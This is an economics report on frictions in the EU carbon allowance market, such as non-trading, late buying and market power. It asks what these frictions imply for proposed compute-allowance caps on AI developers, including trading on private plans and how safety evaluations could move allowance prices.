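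Firms below both thresholds don't have to disclose information about their operations. Six million tonnes is about 0.6% of the system's yearly emissions, so a smaller firm's plans would seldom move the price much on their own. But the surplus of 2006 was spread over thousands of installations, and most of their owners would have had nothing important enough to disclose. Disclosure rules for individual firms can't prevent that kind of surprise, but publishing everyone's emissions at the same time ensures that all traders learn of it together.

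## Did these trading problems stop the EU system from cutting emissions?

The EU system cut emissions despite its trading problems. Emissions stayed under the cap, but the problems shifted part of the expense of meeting it from some companies to others. They probably also made the cap more expensive to meet overall, though it is hard to tell by how much.

### Staying under the cap without trading

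The cap works because the authorities issue a limited number of allowances and nearly every operator surrenders one for each tonne it emits. Total emissions don't depend on whether a firm received an allowance for free or bought it in June or April. A firm that never sells its surplus even lowers emissions for the time being, because nobody else can use those allowances.

The two firms in the first example emitted 180 tonnes whether or not they traded, but they spent €600 more without trading.

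Full compliance doesn't prove that a system reduces emissions, though. If the government had issued 250 allowances to these firms, both could have complied without cutting anything. To find out what the EU system achieved, researchers have to estimate what firms would have emitted without it.

### French factories inside and outside the system

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the rules on which firms are included. A plant that burns fuel comes under the cap if its rated thermal input is at least 20 megawatts. The threshold applies to each plant separately, so firms of similar size can be treated differently. For example, a firm with plants of 25 and 5 megawatts is regulated, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants isn't.

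The study paired 149 regulated French manufacturers with unregulated ones in the same industries that had been as similar as possible in 2000. For each pair, it subtracted the change in the unregulated firm's emissions since 2000 from the change in the regulated firm's. If the regulated firm's emissions had fallen by 25% and the unregulated firm's by 10%, the estimated effect of the EU system would be a cut of roughly 15 percentage points.

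Before trading began in 2005, the two groups' emissions moved closely together. Afterwards, the regulated firms emitted less than their partners' emissions would predict, by about 14% in Phase 1 and 16% in Phase 2. The French firms may have traded more than average, but the system still cut emissions in years when many firms across the EU didn't trade.

Colmer and colleagues found no detectable fall in employment or in value added (a firm's revenue minus what it spends on materials), but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In Phase 1, value added was about 5% lower than expected, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. In Phase 2, it was about 10% higher, with a margin almost as wide. The regulated firms had invested more in cleaner equipment, such as efficient boilers, and the energy savings may have offset some of the expense. They did not import noticeably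 more, so they probably hadn't just moved their dirtiest production abroad.

The main weakness is the matching, because regulated firms had typically emitted about 2.6 times as much in 2000 as the firms they were matched with. When Colmer and colleagues required much closer matches, they lost almost half the sample and none of the effects were statistically significant, although emissions in Phase 1 still appeared to fall. The same paper cites mixed results from other countries, with one study finding a reduction in Norway and others finding none in Germany or Lithuania.

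When a French factory cuts its emissions and sells its spare allowances to a power station elsewhere, the sale doesn't cancel the cut if the comparison is with having no system at all. The power station emits more after buying the allowances, but without the system it could have emitted as much as it liked without buying any.

### Evidence from other studies

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. Based on thirteen studies of the EU system, emissions were an estimated 7.3% lower on average (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 10.5%) than they would have been without a carbon price. The average reduction across all the schemes was 10.4%.

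These averages may be too high, because studies that detect an effect are easier to publish than those that don't. To correct for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues recalculated the overall average using only the roughly 30% of estimates with enough statistical power to detect an effect reliably, and it fell to 6.8%. They also judged 46% of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out hardly changed the average.

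The EU system cut emissions by less than China's pilot trading systems did (13.1%), even though EU allowances cost much more. The meta-analysis suggests that this gap is more likely due to cheaper opportunities to cut emissions in China and differences in other policies than to trading problems.

All of these evaluations compare a real market, including its frictions, to having no carbon price. They don't show how a frictionless EU market would have performed. If the cap were the same and firms eventually used all their allowances, a frictionless market would have produced the same total emissions at a lower cost.

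### What late buyers lose and sellers gain

The April premium mostly moves money from late buyers to sellers. A late buyer surrenders the same number of allowances as if it had bought early. Those allowances cover emissions from the year before, which the higher price can't change.

Part of the premium covers a real cost to banks, which run down their stocks of allowances to supply late buyers. In the model by Borri and colleagues, this cost rises steadily from nothing for the first allowance to the full premium for the last, so it averages half the premium. Late buyers in the model pay roughly €237 million a year in premiums, of which about €118 million, or 70 cents for each allowance bought late, covers the banks' costs.

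The other half is a transfer from buyers to sellers. News about scarcity may well cause part of the April price rise, and that part would be entirely a transfer, because sellers gain from holding allowances that turned out to be worth more.

### When staying out wastes money

Firms that don't trade can do more harm than firms that buy late, because they may leave cheap cuts unmade. Suppose a factory could cut 500 tonnes for €20 each when allowances cost €30. Selling the spare allowances would bring in €5,000 more than the cuts cost. But if trading costs €10,000 a year plus €1 per allowance, as Baudry and colleagues estimated for Phase 2, the factory would lose €5,500 overall. So it doesn't make the cuts, and other firms have to cut those 500 tonnes at about €30 each, which adds about €5,000 to the total cost of cutting emissions.

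This is waste only when compared with a market that has no trading costs, where the factory would have made the cuts and saved €5,000 overall. In the actual market, trading would have used up €10,500 in staff time and fees (if that is what the estimated trading costs consist of). The factory was right to stay out. A regulator could reduce the waste by lowering trading costs, but not by forcing the factory to trade at the existing cost.

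A firm may not trade because it is saving allowances for later or has no cheap emissions cuts to make, so not trading doesn't always mean missing cheap cuts. The non-traders in Baudry and colleagues' data also produced only 10% of emissions, which limits the cheap cuts they could have missed.

Borri and colleagues don't estimate this waste. To do so, they would need each firm's cost of cutting another tonne of emissions, which the registry doesn't record. Their model compares prices and payments under different rules, and they state that these comparisons "are not welfare calculations".

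Colmer and colleagues come closer by putting a ceiling on what French manufacturers spent to cut a tonne of emissions. The highest allowance price in the period was about $53 in 2017 dollars, and they reason that no firm would have paid more than that when it could buy an allowance instead. This assumes that buying was easy, but a firm that found trading expensive might have spent more on cutting emissions to avoid trading. Their conclusion about costs also covers only manufacturing, so the ceiling doesn't measure waste in the whole system.

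### Does it matter who gets the free allowances?

A less direct test for waste is whether a firm's free allocation affects its emissions. In a frictionless market it shouldn't, because using an allowance costs a firm the same whether it has to buy the allowance or could have sold it. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. It lets a government allocate free allowances on grounds of fairness without making the cap more expensive to meet.

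Trading costs can make firms' emissions depend on who receives the free allowances. Suppose an allowance costs €10, and buying or selling one costs another €1. A firm that has to buy pays €11 for each extra tonne it emits, while a firm with a surplus gives up only €9. The first will make cuts that cost up to €11 a tonne, and the second will stop at €9. If the government moved free allowances from one firm to the other, their emissions would change.

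In *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, Zaklan (2023) tested whether losing free allowances changed power producers' emissions. Most producers lost theirs in 2013, but an exception let those in eight countries, mainly in central and eastern Europe, keep many of them. Zaklan compared how the two groups' emissions changed between 2009 and 2017. After matching similar firms, he found no significant difference overall. The larger producers that lost free allowances mostly bought replacements.

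Zaklan's slides on an earlier version of *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (2021) report a fall in emissions of about 6%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The result is therefore consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

Small producers, the lowest quarter by emissions, seemed to behave differently. They cut emissions by about 19% after losing free allowances and didn't buy noticeably more. This is consistent with trading being too expensive for them, though they may also have paid more attention to cutting emissions once they were short of allowances. They produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so their response hardly affected the total.

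However, this result may not be real. In *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) reproduced Zaklan's figures, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they defined small producers as the lowest 20% or 30% instead of the lowest 25%. They agreed that the data don't contradict independence for the sector as a whole, but thought the estimates were too imprecise to show that it holds.

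The results also changed when they classified firms by the free allowances each firm actually received instead of by country. In most of these tests, firms that had lost free allowances emitted more than the others. In some of the tests, they counted a firm as having lost its free allowances if those allowances covered only a small share of its emissions. This may have biased the results, because with the same number of allowances, a firm that emits more has a smaller share covered. It is therefore more likely to be put in that group, even if losing allowances has no effect on emissions.

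Zaklan also notes that power producers are arguably the most sophisticated traders in the system. Manufacturers may respond more to their allocation. His slides cite Venmans's study of Belgian industrial firms, which invested more in cutting emissions when their allocation was below their emissions than when it was above them.

### How Borri and colleagues changed their conclusion

In the 2024 version of their study, Borri and colleagues described the EU market as "strikingly inefficient", with "significant inefficiencies undermining its goals". They argued that non-trading defeats much of the purpose of cap-and-trade, and they counted the extra money that late buyers paid, about €5 billion, as a loss. But they cited the meta-analysis as evidence that carbon pricing works, treated efficiency as a separate test, and didn't claim that the system had failed to cut emissions.

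In the 2026 version, Borri and colleagues drop the claim of inefficiency and decline to call the outcome "Pareto-inefficient" once they take trading frictions and institutional constraints as given. (An outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off.) They now describe the late buyers' loss as a premium paid to other traders.

The basic facts changed much less between the two versions than the conclusion did. The share of firms that don't trade went from about 40% in the earlier version to 37% in the 2026 version, and the average April price rise went from over 10% to 8.6%. The versions differ mainly in what they compare the market with. The later position is easier to defend, since the number of cheap emissions cuts that firms failed to make can't be worked out from the number of non-traders or the April price. The market may still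 work less well than it could, because a regulator can change some of the constraints that the 2026 version takes as given.

### The consequence for a compute cap

The same frictions would probably make a compute cap more expensive to meet without causing developers to exceed it. Suppose a regulator issued 1,000 compute allowances, and one developer kept 100 that it didn't need because selling them wasn't worth the trouble. The other developers would have to share 900. They might pay more for allowances or give up valuable training runs, but total compute use would be below the cap. If many developers waited until just before a deadline to buy, they might have to pay sellers a higher price.

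Total use could exceed the cap if developers used compute without surrendering allowances for it. A developer might hide some of its use, or finish a training run and then find nobody willing to sell it allowances. Under a rule like the EU's, it would pay a penalty and still owe the missing allowances. A compute cap would therefore limit total use only if the regulator could measure compute use and make developers surrender allowances about as reliably as the EU does for carbon.

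## Would AI developers stay out of an allowance market, or buy late?

Many EU firms stay out of the carbon market, or buy at the last minute, because trading earlier is more trouble than it is worth. That would rarely be true of the largest AI developers, which would have too much money at stake. But these companies are so few, and compete so directly, that they might stay out or buy late for reasons that hardly matter among thousands of EU firms.

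### How big a shortfall is worth the trouble

In the simplest model by Borri and colleagues, a firm buys early only if the saving exceeds its access cost. Suppose the access cost is €10,000 and allowances cost 6.8% more at the deadline. Buying early then saves money only if the allowances the firm lacks are worth more than €10,000 ÷ 0.068, or about €147,000.

An EU firm short of 3,700 allowances would need €92,500 to buy them at €25 each. (The 3,700 is the median trading firm's yearly volume, not a measured shortfall.) Buying early would save the firm about €6,300, so it waits. At the same rate, a developer short of allowances worth €500 million would save €34 million, many times the cost of a trading desk.

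A shortfall of that size is plausible. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a guide to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Allowances that added 1% to that bill would cost $500 million.

Both inputs are rough. The €10,000 is the estimated cost of trading at all, and buying early instead of late may cost less. In *Emissions trading with transaction costs*, the best-fitting figure ranged from about €5,000 to €20,000 depending on the year, which would put the threshold between €74,000 and €294,000. The 6.8% comes from a model of a market with thousands of late buyers, and a compute market would have its own premium. But the developer is so far above the threshold that these uncertainties hardly matter. A premium of 0.002% would make it buy early if access cost €10,000.

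The fuller model, in which firms choose how closely to follow the market, gives much the same answer. Suppose the EU firm above, like the median firm, has a 50% chance of reaching the deadline without an opportunity to trade. A developer with the same cost of attention but 5,400 times as much to save would have about a 0.1% chance. Even if attention cost the developer 100 times as much, perhaps because its board had to approve every purchase, the chance would be only about 4%.

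Neither calculation includes the cost of tying up capital. Allowance prices normally rise enough over the year to cover ordinary interest, but a young company may pay a much higher rate. If a developer paid eight percentage points more, holding €500 million of allowances for eleven months would cost it an extra €37 million, slightly more than the €34 million it would save by buying early. It would then buy late, as EU emitters with little capital of their own tend to do, even if its finance staff watched the price every day.

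Firms are more likely to stay out of trading, as some did in the EU, if a scheme covers many smaller users. If trading cost €10,000 a year, the start-ups that Bornstein and Bedi want to help might have too few spare allowances to make selling worthwhile.

Unsold allowances would also make the price harder to predict. *Emissions trading with transaction costs* simulated the EU market from 2008 to 2012 and found that ignoring trading costs halved the predicted price rise from cutting the cap by a sixth. Some firms with spare allowances didn't offer them for sale, so the others had to compete for fewer. A regulator that tightened a compute cap could also underestimate how much the price would rise.

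But many small companies rent their chips from cloud providers. If the provider had to surrender the allowances, it could include their cost in the rent, and its customers would never need to trade. They would look inactive, but no spare allowances would go unused.

### Who uses the compute, and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. The figures are in H100 equivalents, and the last column shows each developer's share of the five companies' total.

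| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because their parent companies also use chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

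The concentration of an allowance market would depend on what the cap covers. The same five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a cap on all AI computing would cover many other companies. A cap on frontier training would cover very few. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems.

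Compute may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading developers started with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. If chip owners had to surrender the allowances, these two developers might not trade at all, and Anthropic would depend on Google, a direct competitor, for allowances as well as for some of its chips.

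Capacity figures also suggest that the inference scheme would require more allowances than Bornstein and Bedi expect. Their estimate of OpenAI's electricity use implies that the company would need about 35 allowances of one megawatt each. But OpenAI reported about 1,900 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and roughly half its compute that year went to inference. Average use is lower than capacity, but OpenAI would probably still need hundreds of allowances.

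### When one developer can move the price

A trader has market power if it can move the price by changing how much it buys or sells. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a permit market in which a single firm has this power. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) sets out the model for one large firm and many small ones.

Suppose that, without a cap, a large developer would use 100 units of compute and a group of small developers would together use another 100. The regulator issues 100 allowances in total, each covering one unit. Each side gives up its least valuable computing first, so it loses about €1 million on the first unit it gives up, €2 million on the second, and €50 million on the fiftieth. If no developer could influence the price, each side would use 50 units and an allowance would cost €50 million.

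Now suppose the large developer gets 80 of the allowances for free and the small ones get 20. In a competitive market it would sell 30. But selling more lowers the price of every allowance it sells. If it sells *x*, the price in millions of euros is 80 − *x*, so its revenue is *x*(80 − *x*), and one more sale brings in only about 80 − 2*x*. Giving up the computing costs it 20 + *x*. It stops selling when

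80 − 2*x* = 20 + *x*,

which gives *x* = 20. So it sells 20 allowances instead of 30, at €60 million each instead of €50 million.

Holding back leaves the large developer €150 million better off and the small ones €250 million worse off. The €100 million difference is waste, because the large developer is doing computing that would have been worth more to the small ones.

If the large developer got 20 free allowances instead of 80, it would buy only 20 more rather than 30, pushing the price down to €40 million. It would have no reason to distort the price only if it got exactly 50, and then it would have no reason to trade either. Market power therefore reduces trading whether the large developer is buying or selling, but in this model it doesn't stop trading.

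Banking, or saving permits for later use, makes a large seller more powerful than a large buyer. Montero describes a market that starts with surplus permits, which firms can bank for when the limit tightens. If one large firm gets the whole surplus, it saves too much and sells too slowly. In his numerical example, the starting price is 55% higher than under competition, and total costs are 28% higher. If small firms get the surplus instead, the large firm would like to keep the price low by buying little. But the small firms expect it to buy more later, so they hold on to their permits, and the starting price is only about 4% lower than under competition.

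A large buyer might also stay away from an auction. Suppose the regulator auctions all 100 allowances and the large developer doesn't bid. The small developers buy them all, and the large one then buys about 33 from them at €33 million each. If it had bid honestly, it would have bought 50 at €50 million each. It does less computing by staying away, but is about €417 million better off. This could matter for Christoph's scheme and Plan A, which would both use auctions. But Montero leaves open whether this works with two large buyers, and a developer that stayed away while its main rivals bid would be leaving the allowances to them.

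The theory is less helpful when every trader is large. Montero gives an example with two equal firms, one of which starts with plenty of permits and the other with none. With almost no small firms around them, a standard extension of Hahn's model predicts that the two will hardly trade, which doubles the total cost compared with a sensible bargain. He considers this unrealistic because two firms with so much to gain could negotiate. A model by Malueg and Yates, which he also reviews, predicts substantial trade among large firms, though still less than would be efficient. That model gives a single answer only because it restricts how firms can bid. Five developers would therefore probably trade too little, but the models disagree about the size of the shortfall.

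### Selling to a rival

A developer might also refuse to sell because the buyer would use the compute to compete with it. Suppose a spare allowance is worth €30 million to its holder and €50 million to a rival. Normally they could agree on any price in between. But if the rival would use the allowance to train a model that takes €25 million of the holder's business, the holder won't sell for less than €55 million, which is more than the rival will pay.

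An EU cement maker could also refuse to sell allowances to a competitor, but the competitor would buy them from a bank. In a market with five developers and no intermediaries, a refusal could seriously hurt the competitor, but only if nearly all the developers refused. If another developer was willing to sell, the holder would lose the €25 million of business anyway, so it might as well make the sale itself.

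Economists call a similar strategy "raising rivals' costs." Montero credits Misiolek and Elder with the argument that a firm with power in its product market has an additional reason to buy or keep permits. He doubts that this shows up clearly in trading. A rival that expands also needs more permits, which supports their price, and a large firm that limits its own output has more permits to sell. In his numerical example these effects cancel out, so the number of permits traded doesn't change, even though permit and product prices are both above competitive levels.

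AI developers already rent computing capacity to each other. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI (now part of SpaceX) up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and OpenAI. So competition doesn't rule out trade when the price is high enough.

These deals took place without a cap, though. xAI was planning a major expansion of Colossus 2 when it rented out Colossus 1, so it could hope to replace the compute it gave up. Under a fixed cap, a developer that sold an allowance could replace it only by buying one from somebody else, so it might well ask a higher price or refuse to sell.

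### Keeping allowances in case they are needed

Even a developer with no wish to hurt its rivals might keep more allowances than it expected to use. Suppose a rival offers €15 million for its spare allowances. The developer sees a 10% chance that it will need them after all, and if it couldn't get replacements, a delayed training run would cost it €200 million. Keeping them avoids an expected loss of €20 million, so it turns down the offer.

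In the EU market, a company with spare allowances could sell them now and buy more later if necessary. In a market of five developers, it couldn't count on finding a seller, particularly if the others were also keeping their spare allowances in case they needed them later. Each developer that held on to its allowances would give the others more reason to do the same, and trading could stop even if there were plenty of allowances in total.

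AI developers have good reason to be unsure how many allowances they will need. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast could sell surplus allowances in January and be short of them by April.

The compute needed for a single training run is also hard to estimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that runs routinely fail partway through and restart from an earlier saved version, and that regulators would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. If they counted it, a developer that planned to use 100 allowances might want 120 before starting. If the run then went smoothly, the developer would have 20 left over, but its rivals would have gone without them for months.

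### What happened in markets with few traders

The most discouraging precedent is the Fox River in Wisconsin, where paper mills and municipal wastewater plants could trade pollution rights from the early 1980s. The potential savings seemed large, yet Montero reports only one documented trade, between a wastewater plant and a paper mill. A small market can therefore fail almost completely, but this case doesn't show that market power was the reason.

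The American market for sulphur dioxide permits worked much better, although four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Montero reviews two studies that found no sign of market power. One compared total emissions up to 2003 with a simulation of perfect competition and found them reasonably close. The other followed the four largest companies, which became heavy buyers from 2000. Two of them, American Electric Power and Southern Company, had sold about 1.1 million and 1.5 million permits by the end of 2000. A dominant buyer would have had no reason to sell any, and a dominant seller would have saved its permits and sold them gradually.

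Neither study compared the permit price with what companies spent to cut another tonne, which would have been a more direct test. The sulphur market is also an optimistic comparison for AI, because many American power companies were local monopolies at the time and could sell permits to each other without helping the buyer take their customers.

California's market for nitrogen oxide permits gave companies a different reason to manipulate trading. According to a study by Kolstad and Wolak that Montero discusses, electricity generators used high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids in the electricity market. This required a market with so few trades that prices varied widely, and a regulator that might later ask generators to explain their bids, but not a large share of the permits. Another study found some California facilities holding more permits than a competitive model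 predicts. Montero suggests market power as a possible cause, but says he is speculating.

Airlines may be a closer match for AI developers, since a slot (the right to land or take off at a busy airport at a set time) can let a competitor onto a profitable route. *An empirical analysis of airport slot trading in the United States* (Fukui, 2010) used slot transfers from 1994 to 1999 to examine whether airlines that held slots had kept others from entering or expanding at four American airports. The results were mixed, which suggests that withholding is a realistic possibility but doesn't happen everywhere.

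### Why the EU model doesn't fit

Borri and colleagues assume that each firm takes the deadline premium as given when it decides how closely to follow the market. They call this "a price-taking approximation for a large number of operators". The assumption is reasonable for a brickworks that buys 3,700 allowances. But if five equally large developers all planned to buy at the deadline and one bought early instead, the premium would fall by a fifth.

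The model also assumes that early purchases don't move the price, which would be wrong for a purchase of €500 million. Suppose that buying this much at once raises the price by 6.8%, that smaller purchases raise it in proportion to their size, and that the price recovers between purchases. A single purchase then costs the developer an extra €34 million, whenever it takes place. Splitting it into two equal purchases reduces the total extra cost to €17 million, and splitting it into twelve equal monthly purchases reduces it to less than €3 million.

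A large developer would therefore want to spread its purchases over the year, as large emitters in the UK already do. It might still buy some allowances in the last month, but only as one part of that plan. If the price didn't recover between purchases, perhaps because rivals had noticed that a large buyer was in the market, spreading them out would save less. (What rivals could learn from such purchases is a separate problem.)

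A late buyer would also face different sellers if only developers could hold compute allowances. It couldn't buy from a bank and would have to negotiate with the few rivals that had allowances to spare. The price would then depend on how badly the buyer needed them and how many rivals were willing to sell, so the 6.8% premium and the formula behind it are of little use in predicting it.

### Paying before the run or after the year

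The deadline for having allowances would mostly determine when developers bought them. A regulator could collect allowances after the year ends, as the EU does, or require developers to hold enough before they start a training run.

If developers surrendered allowances after using the compute, they would know exactly how many they needed, including for failed and repeated work. But they would all face the same deadline. Large developers would probably remember it, but any that had used more compute than planned would be looking for allowances at the same time. If only one company had a surplus, it could charge them almost as much as missing the deadline would cost. Smaller users would probably wait until the last month, as in the EU.

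If developers had to hold allowances before starting a training run, each run would have its own deadline. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators might eventually have to approve frontier runs before they start. His proposal doesn't involve tradeable allowances, but a regulator could check for them at the same point. He writes that only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year each.

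With so few runs, purchases could still bunch by chance. Suppose developers start eight equally large runs a year, at random times, and buy the allowances for each run in the month it starts. There is about a 95% chance that at least two runs will start in the same month, which would then account for at least a quarter of the year's demand. April purchases make up about the same share of EU trading. But everybody knew that the EU's rush would come in April, whereas sellers of compute allowances might not know when to expect a cluster of runs. Developers that trained large models more often would spread their purchases more evenly.

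New chips could make launches coincide more often than they would by chance. Developers waiting for the same generation of chips might all want allowances soon after it arrived, although differences in delivery and installation times would spread their launches out somewhat. This prediction is based on how developers plan their hardware, and would need checking against the dates of actual training runs.

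A developer that had its chips but not its allowances would be in a weak bargaining position. At $15 billion a year, the top price of Anthropic's deal for Colossus, rented chips cost about $41 million a day. The developer could use them for inference or smaller experiments, so it wouldn't lose the full amount, but a seller that knew about the delay could still charge a high price. Belfield points out that companies plan frontier runs long in advance, so a sensible developer would buy its allowances months before launch and perhaps keep some in reserve.

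The proposals differ on this point, and none gives a complete rule. Bornstein and Bedi's yearly cycle implies that companies would settle their accounts afterwards, which suits inference because a company can't predict every question its users will ask. If their scheme covered many small companies and set the same settlement date for all of them, it would be the most likely of the proposals to reproduce both the inactivity and the late buying seen in the EU.

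Christoph doesn't specify when developers must hold permits, but because his permits cover particular training runs, requiring them in advance seems the better fit. Plan A clearly requires permits in advance, but for building chips and robots. Its busy trading periods would therefore depend on when manufacturers planned to expand production, and a company could keep training models on the chips it already had without buying another permit.

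## Would AI developers trade on what they know about their own plans?

Large AI developers would probably know more about the future price of compute allowances than any EU operator knows about the future price of carbon. A developer's own decisions could move the price, and it would know about them before anyone else. But it might struggle to profit from this knowledge, because in a market with so few traders, rivals could infer its plans from a large order.

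### Who would know first

The price of allowances would depend on how much computing developers wanted to do, how many allowances they needed for it, and how many the regulator issued. Different people would learn first about changes in each.

| News | Who would know first | Likely effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| A developer enlarges a training run or brings it forward | The developer | Up |
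| A developer delays or cancels a run | The developer | Down |
| A developer finds a more efficient training method | The developer | Up or down |
| New chips will arrive late | Chip makers, cloud providers and their customers | Down, until the chips arrive |
| A safety evaluation goes badly | The evaluator and the developer | Up, if allowances depend on risk |
| The cap or a compute threshold will change | The regulator | Up or down |

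An EU operator's own news is usually too small to move the allowance price much. Even a company large enough to come under the EU's disclosure rules may account for only about 0.6% of the system's emissions, so cutting its emissions by a third would free 0.2% of the allowances. A developer that uses 28% of all compute allowances, like OpenAI in the earlier comparison of five developers, would free more than 9% if it cancelled a third of its planned computing. In the earlier example of a market with 100 allowances at €50 million each, that would lower the price by about €4.7 million, while freeing 0.2% would lower it by €0.1 million.

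Efficiency discoveries are harder to trade on. A cheaper way to cut emissions nearly always lowers demand for carbon allowances, but a better training method could raise or lower demand for compute. Suppose a developer doubles what it gets out of each FLOP. In Bornstein and Bedi's model with *k* = 1, it would use about 29% less compute, because each further improvement to its model is worth less. But if the value of its computing grew with the square root of its effective compute (FLOPs multiplied by what it gets out of each one), it would want twice as much compute at the same price. The developer could therefore know that its discovery was important without necessarily knowing whether to buy or sell allowances.

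### How a trader uses a secret

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model of trading on private information. It has one insider who knows what an asset will be worth, other traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell whether a large total includes a large order from the insider. To protect themselves, they raise the price by λ for each extra unit traders want to buy.

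Suppose the insider knows that an allowance is worth μ more than its current price. Buying *n* allowances raises the price by λ*n* on average, so the insider gains *n*(μ − λ*n*). This is largest when

*n* = μ/(2λ).

The price then rises by μ/2, so half of what the insider knows reaches the price, whatever the value of λ. But λ decides how much the insider can earn. In Kyle's solution for a single round of trading,

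λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ),

where σᵥ measures how unsure the market makers are about the asset's value, and σᵤ measures the usual size of the other traders' net orders. If σᵥ is €10 million and σᵤ is 20 allowances, λ is €0.25 million. An insider who knows that allowances are worth €10 million more than their price would buy 20 and gain €100 million on average. If σᵤ were only five allowances, the insider would buy five and gain €25 million.

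In the EU carbon market, a well-informed operator's trades are hard to spot among thousands of routine purchases. They would be much easier to spot in a market of five developers, so each developer would have less to gain from trading on what it knows about its own plans.

When Kyle's insider can trade repeatedly, it spreads out its purchases, and the price approaches the true value only gradually. But in later versions of the model, where two or more insiders know the same thing, each tries to trade before the others, and the price adjusts almost at once. Several developers might learn about a late chip delivery at about the same time, so the news would probably affect the price quickly. But if a developer decided to postpone its own run, only that developer would know, so it could spread out its trades.

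The model fits a developer's own plans less well in one respect, because Kyle's insider can't change what the asset is worth, whereas a developer's training run may itself make allowances expensive. If the developer buys 100 allowances early and uses them all, it avoids a higher price but makes no trading profit. It would gain more directly if it secretly cancelled a run and sold the spare allowances before the news got out. Selling 30 allowances at €50 million each, before the news lowered the price to €45 million, could save it up to €150 million. The buyers would probably be its rivals, and after one or two such deals they would start to wonder why anyone was selling.

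### Own plans and other people's secrets

Commodity markets generally let companies trade on their own plans. Kumar (2019), a lawyer who used to work for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives the examples of a farmer, who may sell futures without telling anyone roughly how large the harvest will be, and an airline, which may buy fuel contracts based on how much it intends to fly. If they had to publish their plans first, they would find it harder to protect themselves against price changes.

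When the CFTC adopted its rule against fraud and manipulation in 2011, it explained that traders could break the rule by trading on information they had a duty to keep confidential or had obtained by deception. In one such case, Jon Ruggles, who ran his employer's fuel hedging, used what he knew about its trades to make trades of his own. Kumar reports that the commission fined him and banned him from the industry for life.

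If American law treated compute allowances like other commodities, a developer could buy allowances before announcing a training run, but an employee who knew about the run could not buy them for personal gain. A cloud provider such as Google might learn from chip bookings by Anthropic, a competitor, that a large run was coming. Whether Google could lawfully buy allowances first would depend largely on the confidentiality terms in its contract with Anthropic.

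Under the 2011 rule, a company may also keep quiet or answer "no comment", but it may not mislead. A developer could refuse to discuss its plans with a seller, but it would take a legal risk by saying it had no large run coming up while it was buying allowances for one.

The case for letting companies trade on their plans gets weaker as the companies get larger. One farmer's harvest hardly affects the price of wheat, so whoever trades with the farmer loses almost nothing by not knowing about it, but somebody who sold allowances to a large developer just before it announced a huge run could lose a lot. A large developer could also change its plans to suit its trades. It could sell allowances, announce a delay, buy them back at a lower price and then start the run on time. If it had never intended to delay, this would probably be manipulation, but training runs are often delayed, so a regulator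 would have trouble proving what the developer had intended.

A similar problem has come up with compute futures. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC warns that dominant companies may have a lot of power over the price of compute, most of which is sold privately. It asks how to stop a provider from influencing a futures contract by changing its advertised rates or moving capacity between trading venues. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that American exchanges were still seeking approval for such futures in November 2026. But *The Basis of Intelligence* (Cahill, 2026) notes that similar contracts without an expiry date were already trading offshore by August. If AI companies start using these markets, their trades could provide the first evidence on whether a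 developer's purchases predict the price of compute.

### When a safety evaluation moves the price

Under Christoph's scheme, safety evaluations would affect the allowance price because they would help set each developer's risk multiplier. Suppose the regulator has issued 1,000 allowances and a developer plans a run that needs 100 of them at a multiplier of 1. Evaluators then discover that the developer's safeguards are easy to get around, and the multiplier rises to 1.5. The run now needs 150 allowances, so demand rises by 5% of the total supply although nobody plans to use more compute. A stricter evaluation method that raised every developer's multiplier by a tenth would have the same effect as cutting the cap by about 9%.

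The developer would often foresee a bad result from its own tests of the model, and could buy allowances before the official evaluation. If allowances cost €1 million each and the result would raise the price by 5%, buying all 150 beforehand would save €7.5 million. The developer would also have a reason to delay the evaluation until it had finished buying, which would work against the purpose of the scheme.

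A leak from the evaluator could cost the developer much more. A rival that heard about the result would know that the developer needed 50 more allowances and couldn't start without them, so it could demand a high price.

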